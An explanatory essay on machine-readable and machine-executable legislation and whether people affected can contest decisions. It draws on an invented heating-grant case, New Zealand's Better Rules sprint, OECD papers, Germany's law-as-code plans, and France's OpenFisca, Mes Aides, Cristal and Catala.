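# Machine-readable legislation and whether ordinary citizens can contest the rules

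## How a legal rule becomes a computer's decision

Rules as code is the practice of writing official rules in a form that computers can run, either while the legal text is being drafted or afterwards. Most are rules that governments apply to large numbers of cases, such as those that determine who gets a benefit or how much tax a household owes. The name comes from government work in New Zealand and Australia in 2018 and 2019, and public bodies in Canada, France, Germany and elsewhere have since tried versions of the practice. "Encoding" refers both to translating a legal provision into this form and to the resulting code.

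Much of this practice is older than the term "machine-readable legislation". Benefit agencies have long used software, known as eligibility systems, to decide who gets a benefit and how much. Anyone refused a benefit this way has to find out which rule the agency applied and then get someone to review the decision.

### One rule, from statute to appeal

Suppose a parliament enacts this (invented) rule:

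> A tenant living alone whose monthly income is below 1,500 gets a heating grant of 60 a month; the office may waive the income limit in hardship.

Comparing an income with 1,500 is a calculation. "Living alone" has no statutory definition and, like most ordinary language, it has open texture, meaning that its application to some cases is unsettled. The words "may waive" give officials discretion, the power to choose between outcomes.

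No office could run on that sentence alone, so other people add to it. For American benefits, Beeck Center's *Applying Rules as Code to the Social Safety Net* (2022) traces a path on which Congress passes the statute, federal agencies issue regulations and guidance to interpret it, and the states then write further rules of their own. The heating grant can make do with one extra layer, an agency manual. Its authors decide that income counts in the month in which it reaches the applicant's bank account, and that applicants will declare on a form whether they live alone. Developers then work from the manual:

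```
income = all wages received between the first and last day of the month
alone  = applicant ticked "I live alone"
waived = an officer has recorded a hardship waiver

if applicant is a tenant and alone and (income < 1500 or waived):
    pay 60
else:
    refuse
```

Ana rents a flat and earns 1,400 a month, which is 100 under the limit. Her employer pays her on 1 and 31 March, so her account shows 2,800 for the month. Her brother sleeps at the flat three nights a week. She hesitates before ticking the box because nobody has told her whether a brother counts. The program adds the two wages, compares the total with the 1,500 limit, finds no waiver on file, and returns a refusal.

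Every line ran as the developers intended, but parliament never decided that "monthly income" means money received in a month rather than earned in it. The people who wrote the manual decided that, and the developers built it into the first line. Even the calculation, which looks like the safest part of the rule to automate, depended on an interpretation.

A real eligibility system has more parts than this. *The Shape of Eligibility Systems*, a US Digital Service guide to the software behind Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), lists a data store, often a separate "rules engine" for the eligibility logic, connections to state and federal data sources, and a component that generates notices. In Ana's case, a payroll feed would supply the two payments, the rules engine would apply the code above, and the notice component would print a letter. The letter would give her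 March income, the limit and the result, but would not mention the waiver or how the office assigns wages to months. A decision trace, which records the facts, provisions and steps by which software reached a result in one case, would let Ana see that the office had counted two months' pay in one month.

Ana can now ask for an internal review, in which the same agency reconsiders, or bring an appeal, which an independent tribunal or court decides. A reviewer who reruns the program on the same data will get the same refusal. A tribunal starts from the statute, and could well hold that a wage belongs to the month in which Ana earned it. Whether she gets that far depends on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision, or the rule behind it, and have it changed. Challenging the rule matters here because the first line of the program will catch anyone whose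 employer pays twice in a calendar month, and Ana can win her 60 without that line being changed.

### Readable, executable, learned

Law is machine-readable when someone has marked up its text so that software can find and sort its parts. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) describes the usual method of embedding tags that label a document's structure and the meaning of its contents. One widely known set of tags, Akoma Ntoso, began as a response to a United Nations project for African legislatures. If the heating-grant rule were tagged this way, a search tool could list it with every other statute that contains an income limit, but could not determine whether Ana qualifies. The rule would also have to be machine-executable, meaning that software can apply it to facts and return a result.

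Writers use the terms inconsistently. Older New Zealand and OECD papers call executable law "machine-consumable", while Ma and Wilson treat "readable" and "consumable" as synonyms, so a government that announces machine-readable law may or may not mean law that a computer can execute. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has recently tried to clarify the terms. Its *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) defines "law as code" as a machine-executable version of the law in force that the state authorises and shares as public infrastructure. Under this definition, the legal text stays binding, and interpretive and discretionary elements remain visible instead of being "silently converted into deterministic rules". This is a demanding design goal. The program that refused Ana meets it for the waiver, which has its own line, but not for income, where the program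 calculates a figure using one of two possible meanings and doesn't show that there was a choice.

Executable code also need not automate much of a decision. The Computer-Readable Legislation Project (CRLP) at Jersey's legislative drafting office places the approaches on a spectrum. At one end, the computer reads only the if-then structure of a law and guides a human reader through it. At the other, a social security program sends the payment to the claimant's bank. Jersey's drafters prefer the less automated end. Where the law contains an undefined word or a discretion, a person has to supply the answer, and the code maps which question comes next. Many other accounts of rules as code hold that discretionary provisions do not suit it at all, which, as the Jersey drafters point out, assumes that the aim is to do without a human decision-maker.

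All of this concerns rules that people write by hand, which computer scientists call symbolic AI. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, take care to separate it from machine learning, in which software derives statistical patterns from data and usually contains no rules that anyone wrote. An agency might, for example, train a model on thousands of old heating-grant files and use it to score new claims for their likelihood of error. If a high score sent Ana's file to an investigator, she could not point to a line that misread the statute, because no line of the model corresponds to a section of it. (Language models blur the picture slightly. The experiments in Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* used them to translate American benefit policy into code, but code of that kind is still a set of rules that a person can check.)

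This advantage is easy to overstate, because a hand-written rule that the agency keeps to itself is no more transparent to Ana than a statistical score. The OECD's *Law as Code for Procedures of Public Administration* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI projects, credits executable logic rules with ensuring "transparency, explainability and predictability". Such rules may ensure predictability, but they don't ensure transparency if the agency can keep them secret.

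### Who encodes, when, and in whose sight

Agencies have mostly kept their coded rules to themselves. CRLP observes that tax and social security departments have run their calculations on computer programs for decades, which counts as rules as code on a loose enough definition. The OECD's *Cracking the Code*, the 2020 paper that did most to spread the idea, accepts that coded versions of rules "exist widely today", often in proprietary business software. Each organisation translates the rules for itself, which the OECD's 2026 consultation says duplicates work and produces inconsistent results. Two offices can apply the same statute using programs that give different answers.

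Outsiders can see little of how legal rules become computer decisions. The Digital Benefits Network, a Georgetown University group that studies American benefit systems, reports that 35 states now offer combined applications for three or more programmes. It also says that the documents on how states build and operate such systems are often available only to insiders.

Law without code is not really an option in the welfare state, but it is still open who encodes the law, when they do it and who can inspect the result. *Cracking the Code* similarly describes its proposal as a change in "when, how, by and for whom rules are made".

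Jersey's drafters want to encode a law's logic while the bill is still a draft, so that they can correct any mistakes in the text that the coding reveals. If somebody had encoded the heating grant before the vote, they would have had to ask what "monthly income" meant, and parliament could have answered. After enactment, whoever writes the manual has to answer that question instead.

CRLP describes encoding the law in layers, each written by a different body. The drafting office would publish only the logic explicit in the text. A government department would add code for its own interpretation, a regulator would add its guidance, and a business or advice agency would add its procedures. Each layer rests on further assumptions and is easier to challenge in court than the one beneath it. The line that defeated Ana belongs to the department's layer, but nobody could tell it apart from the statute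 if the layers were combined in a single program without labels.

Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf worry most about whether people will be able to see the encoded law. Governments and commercial publishers controlled online access to statutes and judgments until the mid-1990s, and they expect the same monopoly over encoded law unless governments publish their code under open licences. They have a stake in this because they help run AustLII, a free legal database with its own encoding platform, but their argument does not depend on that platform. If people should be able to read the law that governs them, the same seems to hold for the encoded version that an office applies.

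According to the OECD's consultation, law as code "neither changes the law nor affects its interpretation". Laurence Diver is less sure, and argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that the effect depends on who uses the code and at what stage in the life of a rule, from drafting to enforcement. One of his examples is a benefits calculator whose output people treat as legally accurate even when it is wrong. The two positions are compatible up to a point. The developers did not change what the heating-grant statute meant, but Ana still did not receive her grant.

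### The British Nationality Act program

Lawyers and logicians debated this long before any government took it up. In the 1950s the American scholar Layman Allen proposed using symbolic logic in legal drafting. Ma and Wilson recount that he found eight possible readings of one section of a sales statute, and that courts tended to adopt just one of them.

In an experiment that people still cite, computer scientists at Imperial College London translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language built on formal logic. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) reports that Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. She covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages. Her translation had around 500 rules, of which about 150, on how people acquire citizenship, ran on a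 microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

The program worked backwards. To establish that Peter was a citizen, it looked for a rule with that conclusion and broke down each of the rule's conditions until it reached plain facts, such as a date of birth, which the user typed in. The user could type "why" to learn the reason for a question, or "how" to see the chain of rules behind an answer. Forty years ago, the program was already giving its users a decision trace, which Ana did not get.

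The team treated undefined terms in the simplest way. The program could assume that the term applied and give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." It used two rules for ministerial discretion, one for the standard case and one that applied only if the minister so decided. Both methods leave the decision to a person. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program*, a review from a European research project on computational law, warns that the person using the program may answer differently from a court, and only the court's answer has authority. Ana gives this kind of answer when she ticks the "I live alone" box.

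The most instructive difficulty came from the Act's rule that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. If the rule was encoded straightforwardly and nobody knew who the parents were, the program could not prove that either of them qualified, so it inferred that neither did and failed to conclude that the baby was a citizen. The Act requires the opposite. Sergot and colleagues, who were reading the statute closely and had no caseload or deadline, spotted the problem and rewrote the condition so that it could count against a child only when both parents were known.

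Philip Leith, who had begun a doctorate on legal expert systems as a believer in them, attacked the Imperial College team in a 1986 article, *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*, accusing it of a "muddled view of the legal process". The dispute reached *The Guardian* the following spring, and Robert Kowalski, the group's leading figure, replied there. Leith (2010) restates his case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, arguing that the programmers treated law as a core of agreed rules, when its meaning comes out of a contest between sides. He draws on interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules. One barrister thought the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith finds the idea of two litigants in court with rival printouts ludicrous.

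Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the 1986 paper, which disclaims any attempt to simulate legal reasoning. The team had picked a new statute partly because no court had yet ruled on it. Leith's criticism applies more to the promises around the paper, such as Kowalski's claim in 1980 that logic was the "only one language suitable for representing information". His barristers also worked on disputes, and few heating grants ever reach a barrister. Leith concluded that legal expert systems came out "not much different from a list of boxes to tick". That is a failure if the aim is a robot lawyer, but such a list is useful to a benefits office, though his objection becomes serious again when a claimant disputes one of the boxes.

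### Three claims to test

A clerk working from a paper manual might also have refused Ana. Critics of encoding therefore have to show that it leaves people worse off than the manuals and clerks it replaces or assists.

One such charge is that encoding narrows interpretation, because once a program contains a single reading of "monthly income", officials stop considering the other. Another is that it narrows appeal, because claimants who keep every formal right of challenge may be unable to see what to challenge, or may face a reviewer who repeats the program's result. The last is that encoding could weaken legal literacy, which is how well people know their rights. Ana could learn to fill in the form perfectly and never discover that the office can waive the limit. The OECD predicted the opposite in *Cracking the Code*, saying that with official coded rules, people would have less need of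 costly experts to understand what the law gives them.

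## What New Zealand tested and the OECD proposed

The heating-grant manual had to define "monthly income" because nobody had asked what it meant while the bill was still a draft. In early 2018 the New Zealand government tried to raise such questions sooner by having drafters and programmers write a law and its code together, in a three-week project called Better Rules. The OECD's 2020 paper presents the project as the pioneer of rules as code, and Germany is now buying software for a later version of the same idea.

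### The Better Rules sprint

The Service Innovation Lab, a government unit for redesigning public services, hosted the project. Its *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) lists a core team of nine: five people from the tax department, two from the business ministry, a drafter from the office that writes New Zealand's bills, and a software developer on loan from a company. Treasury and parliamentary officials, lawyers, a think tank and people from local technology firms also took part in workshops.

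The list includes nobody who took part as a ratepayer, an employee or a benefit claimant. The team did draw on an earlier study of the difficulties that rebate applicants met. It also set out to learn how affected people could "effectively and genuinely" help shape the rules, and in its diagram of existing practice it criticised their involvement as "too little, too late".

The team picked two Acts that were already causing trouble. The Rates Rebate Act 1973 reduces rates, the local property tax, for homeowners on low incomes. The rebate was worth at most $620 a year, and fewer people claimed it than the government wanted. The Holidays Act gives employees four weeks' paid leave a year but is written as if everyone works a standard week. If an employee's shifts keep changing, it is hard to calculate, even with payroll software, how much of a week's leave she uses by taking a Thursday off.

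For each Act, a group first drew a concept model, a diagram of the things the law mentions and the links between them. In the rates-rebate diagram, a ratepayer "owns" a residential property and "cares for" a dependant. The group then drew a decision model, which breaks the final question (how much subsidy is this person entitled to?) into smaller ones, such as whether she lives in the property, what the household earns and how many dependants she has. From these diagrams, the group wrote three versions of the rule side by side: legal text, software code, and pseudocode, which is structured English a programmer can work from.

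Most of the interpreting happens in the diagrams. Once the decision model lists what counts as income, the programmer has little left to choose, and the drafter can put the same list into the bill. The order matters for anyone who later wants to contest the rule, because parliament can see and change a choice that is written into the bill.

The holidays group began by modelling the Act as it stood. Someone then noticed possible links with other entitlement schemes, such as the Working for Families tax credits, which suggested a way to redesign annual leave. The group's published rule statements count leave in hours, which build up as the employee works. For someone with an unpredictable work pattern, the statements include only an exception and an open question about what should happen, even though the Act already served these workers badly. The group also drafted legal text and code for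 its new scheme but did not publish them, because nobody had asked it for new policy. It was right to hold them back, and the episode also shows how easily modelling a rule can lead to changing it.

The team concluded that laws written without code in mind are hard to turn into code, and that the remedy is to have policy, drafting, design and software people work together. It also concluded that not all legislation suits encoding. Good candidates include calculations, eligibility tests that depend on facts, and procedures that people repeat often, such as the 14 steps for certifying raw milk. Its example of a poor candidate is a law that sets up a public body, because such a law takes effect only once.

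That example concerns usefulness. The team addressed the harder problem of judgement in its advice to drafters, which was to distinguish conditions like "reasonableness" from facts like age. It told them to put the uncertain conditions as low in the decision model as possible and to consider putting the most exclusive condition first. This is a tidy design, but an applicant who fails an early factual test may never reach the question that calls for someone's judgement.

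The sprint ended before the team could test two hypotheses. One was that people could try out draft rules through a simple interface before enactment, and the other was that feedback from systems running the rules could be used to improve them. Either test could have shown the rules to the people they applied to. The sprint showed that a mixed team can write law and code together, but it did not show that anyone outside the team can find a mistake in the result.

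### The rates-rebate sample

The published sample covers who is eligible and how much they get. The Service Innovation Lab calls its formula for the amount a simplified version of the real calculation, and the software a "very simplistic" model. The dollar figures below are therefore not what any New Zealander would have received. In plain words, the code does this:

```
if there are no dependants: treat the number as 1
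if the rates bill is zero:  treat the bill as 1

subsidy = (income - 15000) / (dependants x 0.1 x rates bill)
```

Only the last line of the code has a counterpart in the legal text, a formula that the web version of the report prints on a single line, with a slash and no brackets. The code supplies the grouping. The missing brackets could be an accident of typesetting, so it would be unfair to count them as a conflict between text and code. Typesetting can't explain the first line, which a programmer added with a comment saying that the program must not divide by zero.

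Take a household with an income of $25,000 and a rates bill of $2,000.

| Dependants | Formula in the text, grouped as in the code | Result from the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no result, because it divides by zero | $50 |
| 1 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $25 | $25 |
| 4 | $12.50 | $12.50 |

A household with no dependants gets the same subsidy as a household with one. The amounts make no sense as policy, because they fall as the family grows, and a household earning $35,000 with one dependant would get $100, twice as much as the poorer household. The second safeguard treats a rates bill of zero as one dollar, so the code divides $10,000 by 0.1 and returns a subsidy of $100,000.

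The first line is ordinary good programming practice, since it keeps the program from stopping with an error. But it also decides what a household without dependants should get, which the legal text leaves open. A legislature might want to give that household nothing, the same as a one-child family, or an amount from a separate formula. A couple with one child who objected to being treated like a couple with none would not find the rule they wanted to challenge in either the legal text or the pseudocode.

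The team wrote that developing the versions in unison had kept them aligned, "eliminating translation errors and quickly identifying omissions and gaps". The sample supports the claim about identifying gaps better than the claim about eliminating translation errors. Writing the code exposed a gap in the formula, but the fix was made only in the code and never in the text, even though a drafter and a developer were working on the same project.

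The sample contains other slips. The decision model counts a relative as a dependant if the link is by blood, marriage, civil union, de facto relationship or adoption. The pseudocode includes only blood and marriage, which could exclude an adopted brother. For children, the decision model sets seven conditions, including that the ratepayer mainly cares for the child and that the child depends on her financially. The pseudocode requires only that the child is under 18 and lives at the property, so a lodger's daughter would count. These differences don't show in the software because it takes the number of dependants as an input. Whoever supplies that number has to work out the difficult part of the rule, as with the "I live alone" box on Ana's form.

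The code for people in retirement villages has a more obvious error. It sets "has a residential unit" to false and then requires it to be true, so the program as printed would reject every resident. The false value is probably a placeholder that someone meant to overwrite.

These faults bear on the claim that writing law and code together closes the gap between them. A programmer could fix them all in an afternoon, and they are no reason to condemn a three-week demonstration. But the team's versions diverged even with a short rule, no live caseload and the right professions involved. Nobody tried an appeal on the sample. Even a mock appeal, by an applicant who had no dependants and wanted to know how the office had reached her figure, would have revealed the invisible rule.

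### SmartStart and what followed

During the sprint, the lab was also building two public tools from encoded rules. One was a calculator that showed low-income homeowners what rates rebate they could expect and took them through the application. The other was part of SmartStart, an online service for people having a baby, and showed them what financial support they might get. The lab encoded eleven kinds of help under the Social Security Act 2018, from the Childcare Subsidy to Sole Parent Support, along with tax credits and paid parental leave.

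The Service Innovation Lab later conceded that the code behind the SmartStart tool was essentially "yet another siloed version of the rules". A new parent could therefore get one answer from SmartStart and a different one from the agency that paid the benefit, and only the agency's answer determined whether she was paid. SmartStart might still have helped her a good deal by telling her about a payment she had never heard of, but it could not show how the agency's own program would treat her claim.

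The exercise most relevant to discretion came later, with the Accident Compensation Corporation, which insures New Zealanders against injury. Over several weeks, a group went through the entitlement clauses of the corporation's Act to see where officials use discretion, and then looked at how to encode them. It encoded the provisions on rehabilitation and on loss of potential earnings using OpenFisca, a French open-source program. The corporation judged the approach valuable. The lab lists the participants as policy, operational and legislative specialists, service designers and software developers. Injured people are again missing from the list, and the lab mentions no attempt to run a disputed claim through the new model.

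By 2019 Better Rules had become a separate programme under the business ministry. Other agencies took up parts of it. Wellington's city council began encoding some of its district plan to help people through the planning process, and the primary industries ministry explored the method for new food-safety law. The New Zealand Law Foundation funded a nine-month study of the constitutional questions, published in 2021 as *Legislation as Code*.

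The lab's history of the work ends around mid-2020, with several of these projects unfinished. In July 2026 the OECD listed seven countries that have explored the approach: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand. That list records past experiments and does not establish that the encoded rules in SmartStart or the rebate calculator are still in use. Nothing in these accounts indicates that New Zealand began routinely enacting law and code together, which was the aim of the sprint.

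### What the OECD claimed in 2020

*Cracking the Code* brought the New Zealand experiment to a much wider audience. James Mohun and Alex Roberts wrote it as an OECD working paper, so it does not represent the OECD's official views. Agencies and companies already run coded rules, but Mohun and Roberts are interested in a more ambitious approach. A government would draft an official coded version of a rule at the same time as the text, let each draft influence the other, and publish both so that agencies and businesses could use the code directly. They say the two versions should correspond one to one, a property they call isomorphism.

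The OECD paper lists many expected benefits of official machine-readable legislation. People would be spared the cost of expert advice, and ministers could simulate a reform before passing it. Rules that are "open, accessible and contestable" would replace the opaque systems that agencies run today. The paper also notes that experiments had been limited and that no government was known to be doing this on a large scale.

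The OECD paper follows New Zealand in holding that the best candidates for encoding are prescriptive rules that leave little discretion and that many people use repeatedly. In one of the paper's imagined futures, Mohun and Roberts warn that governments may choose the easiest rules for their first trials and so learn little about what encoding cannot do. The warning applies to the real pilots too. New South Wales, whose programme began in 2018, built a form generator that lets agencies put questions to the public and draw every answer from one shared set of coded rules, but a misreading of the law in that set can spread to every form that uses it. Jersey's drafters chose harder provisions, with undefined words and discretions. Canada also ran experiments after New Zealand's.

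The paper is weakest on the people the rules apply to. It says it was unclear whether any project had built feedback from citizens and businesses into the making of coded rules. Its best example of public involvement is Washington DC, which for a time put its laws on GitHub, a website where programmers share and correct each other's work. People there could question officials about the law, but the city had published only machine-readable text, not executable rules that people could test against their own circumstances.

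In a passage on governance, Mohun and Roberts suggest that rules as code "might negate the need for some forms" of administrative appeal, because it reduces ambiguity. But they later make "appealability" one of their principles. They write that coding errors are inevitable, so there must be ways to correct the code or appeal against it. The more legal force a country gives its code, the more important it is that a human can review the decision.

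The second position is sounder. Less ambiguity would prevent some appeals, mainly those in which both sides are unsure what the rule means and would accept a clear answer. It would not have prevented Ana's dispute, because the program that refused her was already unambiguous but applied a reading that a tribunal could well reject. Other appeals depend on facts, such as whether a brother who stays three nights a week lives in the flat, and clearer code would not settle those. A drop in appeals after encoding would also be hard to interpret, since decisions might have improved or claimants might no longer be able to see what to dispute.

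In the imagined future where some governments adopt rules as code and others don't, people win court cases against the interpretations built into the code. The paper lists these cases among the "high profile failures". The coding did fail, but the system worked for the people who brought the cases.

The paper leaves several legal questions open, including whether a government is liable when someone relies on incorrect official code. It also reports an objection from a critic named McIntyre, who feared that letting machines apply legislation would replace the evolving values of judges with the values of programmers. The reply is that programmers already interpret the law out of sight, and official code would at least bring this into the open. That is a fair answer, but it depends on governments publishing the code and on somebody outside government being able to act on what they find.

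### Law as code and the German programme

The New Zealand team hoped to give text and code "equivalent reliance", so that people could depend on either. It left open which versions a parliament should enact or otherwise treat as authoritative, a question the Service Innovation Lab listed for further work. By 2020 the OECD was calling the code official while describing its legal status as unresolved. The 2026 consultation settles the question, at least on paper, by making the legal text the only binding source.

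This helps anyone who wants to challenge a decision. If the rates-rebate sample were real law, a household that lost money because the code contained an invented rule about dependants could cite the text and argue that the code had no authority to add to it. If the text and the code were equally reliable, the office could cite the code to defend its decision.

In the consultation, the OECD also proposes encoding much more than the sprint attempted, including conditions, exceptions, time limits, the division of responsibilities and discretionary powers. Each encoded element would have to stay linked to its source in the law. In 2018 the aim of encoding rules was to improve public services, but the OECD now argues that as AI systems become able to carry out functions of the state, governments need to keep control of the legal logic those systems follow.

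The consultation says that law as code "eliminates the translation gap" between legal text and practical application, but it also says that the code will leave interpretive and discretionary elements visible and undecided. If so, somebody still has to decide them before an office can pay or refuse a claim, and a gap remains at the points where people are most likely to disagree. A more modest promise, that the gap becomes visible and occurs at the same points for everyone, would be easier to keep and probably more useful to a claimant.

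SPRIND, the German federal agency that funds breakthrough innovations, started the consultation and gives law as code high priority. Its programme page, *Law as Code*, describes a missing function between making the law and applying it, which it calls providing the law. Statute books once did this job, and PDF files do it now. In future, the state would supply an authorised, versioned model of the law's logic for courts, agencies, businesses and citizens to use.

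SPRIND says, in nearly the same words as the OECD, that providing the law in this way neither changes it nor decides individual cases. Yet on the same page it describes governments as choosing between leaving the application of law to AI and having the state determine "with binding effect how our law is to be understood" in digital form. A binding statement of how to understand a law is an interpretation, whatever the issuing institution calls it. The problem is greater if courts consult the same model. Ana's best hope was a tribunal that would start from the statute. A tribunal that started from the authorised model would see the office's reading of "monthly income" before hearing hers, unless the model marked that reading as open to dispute.

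SPRIND calls for binding procedures to review and authorise the code, and for a constitutionally sound division of responsibility. It invites civil society to join experts from law, technology, government and business in the consultation. An advice charity could speak for claimants there, but the consultation is about principles and does not involve contesting individual decisions.

Germany's digital ministry is further along in practice. *Law as Code*, a slide presentation by Schmid from the ministry's law-as-code desk, describes legal provisions as essentially models of processes or decisions, and so "basically algorithms", a view Leith attacked in 1986. The plans are more cautious. The code would exist alongside the text, and automation would go only as far as the logical structure of a rule allows. The favoured method is rulemapping, which turns a provision into a visual tree of conditions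 and exceptions that drafters can use to write a law and officials can use to apply it.

In June 2026 the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung put out a tender for the software, titled *Rahmenvereinbarung über die Bereitstellung einer Software* (2026). It is worth up to 4 million euros, covers 48 months with a possible one-year extension, and can go to as many as three suppliers. The software is for law-making, with training and "legal engineering" as possible extras. Price counts for 40 per cent of the award and quality for 60. The published headings under quality are the software, support, training, legal engineering and key staff. None of them covers how a member of the public would read a rulemap or report a mistake in one. The ministry could have asked bidders to show this, even though a tool for drafters doesn't need an appeals process.

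Hesse (2026), in *Gesetze als Programmcode*, reports that Germany's digital ministers approved a larger trial, a three-year test of law as code due to start in early 2027 with federal, state and local authorities taking part. Software may apply clear-cut rules, but people will still decide cases that involve discretion. The New Zealand sample is a reason for caution about where to draw that line, because the rule about dependants appeared in a plain calculation, the sort of provision generally considered safe to automate.

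The trial will draw on a project in Thuringia that since October 2025 has used rule-based logic and AI to speed up building permits in two districts. According to the ministry, the project has successfully checked several dozen applications. That figure shows that the software could process the applications, but not whether an applicant or a neighbour disagreed with a result, or what they could have used to argue against it. Building permits would be a good place to find out, since a refusal can stop an applicant from building a house and an approval can lead to a neighbour's view being blocked.

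## France: a public model of the law and a closed payment system

France has had a public, machine-executable model of its tax and benefit rules since 2011, fifteen years before Germany's tender. Anyone can download the model, OpenFisca, and read how it calculates a family's benefits. The office that pays those benefits runs different software, which almost nobody outside the office can follow.

### OpenFisca

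OpenFisca has a calculation engine that works for any country, and "country packages" that each hold one country's rules. A package consists mostly of variables and parameters, as OpenFisca's *Tax and Benefit System* explains. A variable is anything that has a value for a person or group, such as a salary or a child benefit. Parameters are the rates and ceilings that governments keep changing. OpenFisca stores them with dates, so a calculation for March 2024 uses the ceiling that applied then.

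OpenFisca's *Variables* lists what programmers record for each variable, including whom it applies to, the period it covers, its formula and the legislation behind it. In simplified form, the heating grant would look something like this:

```
parameter  income_limit
    from 2025-01    1450
    from 2026-01    1500

variable   heating_grant
    applies to    household
    period        month
    reference     Heating Grant Act, section 1
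    formula       60 if tenant and lives_alone
                     and monthly_income < income_limit
                  otherwise 0
```

Here `monthly_income` would be another variable with its own formula. Ana, or more likely an adviser who reads code, could trace the grant back to the line that adds up the wages paid during the month and see the interpretation that cost her the money. The reference attached to that line might mislead them, because it could cite the Act even though the interpretation comes from the manual.

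A package also contains tests, which are short files that list some inputs and the correct result. OpenFisca's example is a flat tax on salaries, where a salary of 0 should produce a tax of 0 and a salary of 2,000 should produce a tax of 500. A test is a convenient way to object to a formula. Ana's test would enter two payments of 1,400 in March, one of them for February's work, and give 60 as the correct grant. The test would fail, and the package's maintainers would have to decide whether the test or the formula was wrong. Their decision would affect her claim only if the benefits office used the same formula.

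Benefits also depend on who lives with whom. French law groups people into families, tax households and ordinary households, and OpenFisca's *Key concepts* gives each person a role in the group, such as parent or child. OpenFisca's *Using the /calculate endpoint* requires every person to belong to one group of each kind. A user describing Ana's flat would therefore have to put her brother, who lives there part-time, entirely in her household or in another.

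Other programs can use the rules through a public programming interface. They send a description of the people and the name of the variable they want, and get back its value. Economists can also run an entire population survey through the model to estimate what a reform would cost. According to Interoperable Europe, the European Union's portal for sharing public software, the model's users include the Institut des Politiques Publiques, a research institute, and LexImpact, which lets members of the National Assembly simulate amendments to tax law. Paris and Rennes have added their local benefits as extensions.

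The OpenFisca Association, a French non-profit with Matti Schneider as its executive director, now maintains the software. As of June 2026, its fundraising page on Open Collective, *OpenFisca*, had recorded only €15,790.60 in total contributions and a single expense of €239.82. Most of the work on French law happens outside the association. A government institution is mainly responsible for coding the principal national benefits, according to Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022), a profile of the Mes Aides benefits calculator. That work was continuing in spring 2026, when an automated summary of code changes by Exceeds AI listed new April amounts for family allowances, unemployment benefits and the minimum income.

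### Mes Aides and its successor

Many people used the model through Mes Aides ("my benefits"), which a team at beta.gouv.fr, a government incubator for digital services, started in 2014. The team wanted to help people who miss out on benefits because they don't know about them. A visitor could check 28 benefits in under seven minutes without signing in. Between 2017 and 2019, 4,628,583 visitors completed a simulation and saw their results.

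The project averaged two full-time staff and cost €1.23 million from 2014 to 2019. Even counting only the simulations completed in the last three years, each one cost about 27 cents. The staff could not build the model from the statutes alone and had to ask the benefit agencies how the rules worked. Publishing the code therefore made some of the agencies' internal knowledge public.

Not every agency welcomed this. In 2017 the government launched a second simulator, mesdroitssociaux.gouv.fr, which ran alongside Mes Aides until a contentious arbitration gave the Ministry of Solidarity and Health sole responsibility for calculating social benefits. In 2020 the ministry's closed simulator absorbed Mes Aides, which was open. The dispute was about which agency had the authority to calculate benefits, though there is also a fair argument for having one official estimate, as the trouble with New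 Zealand's SmartStart suggests.

The successor covers almost 60 benefits, about twice as many as Mes Aides did. Digital Government Hub, in its most recent update of September 2024, describes its source code as unpublished. The state developed it with a private contractor, and users have to log in before they can run a simulation. (Interoperable Europe lists a national social-rights portal among OpenFisca's users in an undated entry, so some of the rules behind the site may be public even if its own code is not.)

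Both changes make it harder to investigate a suspected mistake. When Mes Aides produced a surprising figure, an adviser could look up the formula. With its successor, the adviser can see that the estimate differs from the payment but cannot trace the reason. The login also makes it harder for people to try out awkward facts, such as a partner who lives with them part of the time, without first telling the state who they are.

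The original open simulator remained available at mes-aides.org, and the government's site for people under 30, 1jeune1solution, uses roughly the same code to cover more than 500 benefits. A 25-year-old could thus use an open calculator on a government site while her mother had to log in to a closed one, though neither calculator determines what they receive.

### Cristal

The national family benefits fund, CNAF, calculates family and housing benefits with a system called Cristal, which dates from about 1997 and is written in COBOL, a mainframe-era business programming language. In *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, a talk on official tax and benefit software, Merigoux (2022) puts CNAF's COBOL code for its various benefits at 6.9 million lines. The main income-tax program has about 100,000 lines.

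Housing benefit alone goes to more than 5.5 million recipients and costs around €18 billion a year. It consists of three benefits, created in 1945, 1971 and 1977, with six methods of calculation, four different formulas and many exceptions. A tenant who thinks her payment is wrong can read all 80 pages the government publishes on the calculation and still not know how the computer arrived at her amount.

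In *Règles, calcul et politique*, a talk on housing benefit, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) describe what happened when researchers tried to compare the benefit's source code with the laws and regulations it was supposed to follow. Denis Merigoux is a computer scientist at Inria, France's national institute for computing research, and Marie Alauzen is a sociologist who studies the state's use of digital technology.

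Their accounts of the obstacle seem to conflict. The abstract of their paper, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, says they worked "lacking access to Cristal". In the talk, they say CNAF had published Cristal's code, but that it was unreadable and unusable because it was in COBOL and depended on a special software-engineering tool. They also say CNAF had not published a newer component, which was built around 2018 with an Oracle product and used a proprietary language.

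The accounts are consistent if "access" means being able to read and run the calculation. CNAF had released a mass of code that outsiders could not use, and had withheld the newer component. Nobody could trace one tenant's claim through the published code to a payment. According to the talk, even the ministries that supervise CNAF had no access to the code and lacked the expertise to inspect or rebuild it, and the improvement targets they set for CNAF were ones that CNAF had chosen.

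### Rebuilding the calculation in Catala

The team decided to rewrite the housing-benefit program from the legal texts. It used Catala, a programming language that *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced for this kind of work. A lawyer and a programmer go through the law together, article by article, and write the code for each passage beneath it. Because text and code stay in one document, a reader who doubts a line of code can check it against the legal text just above.

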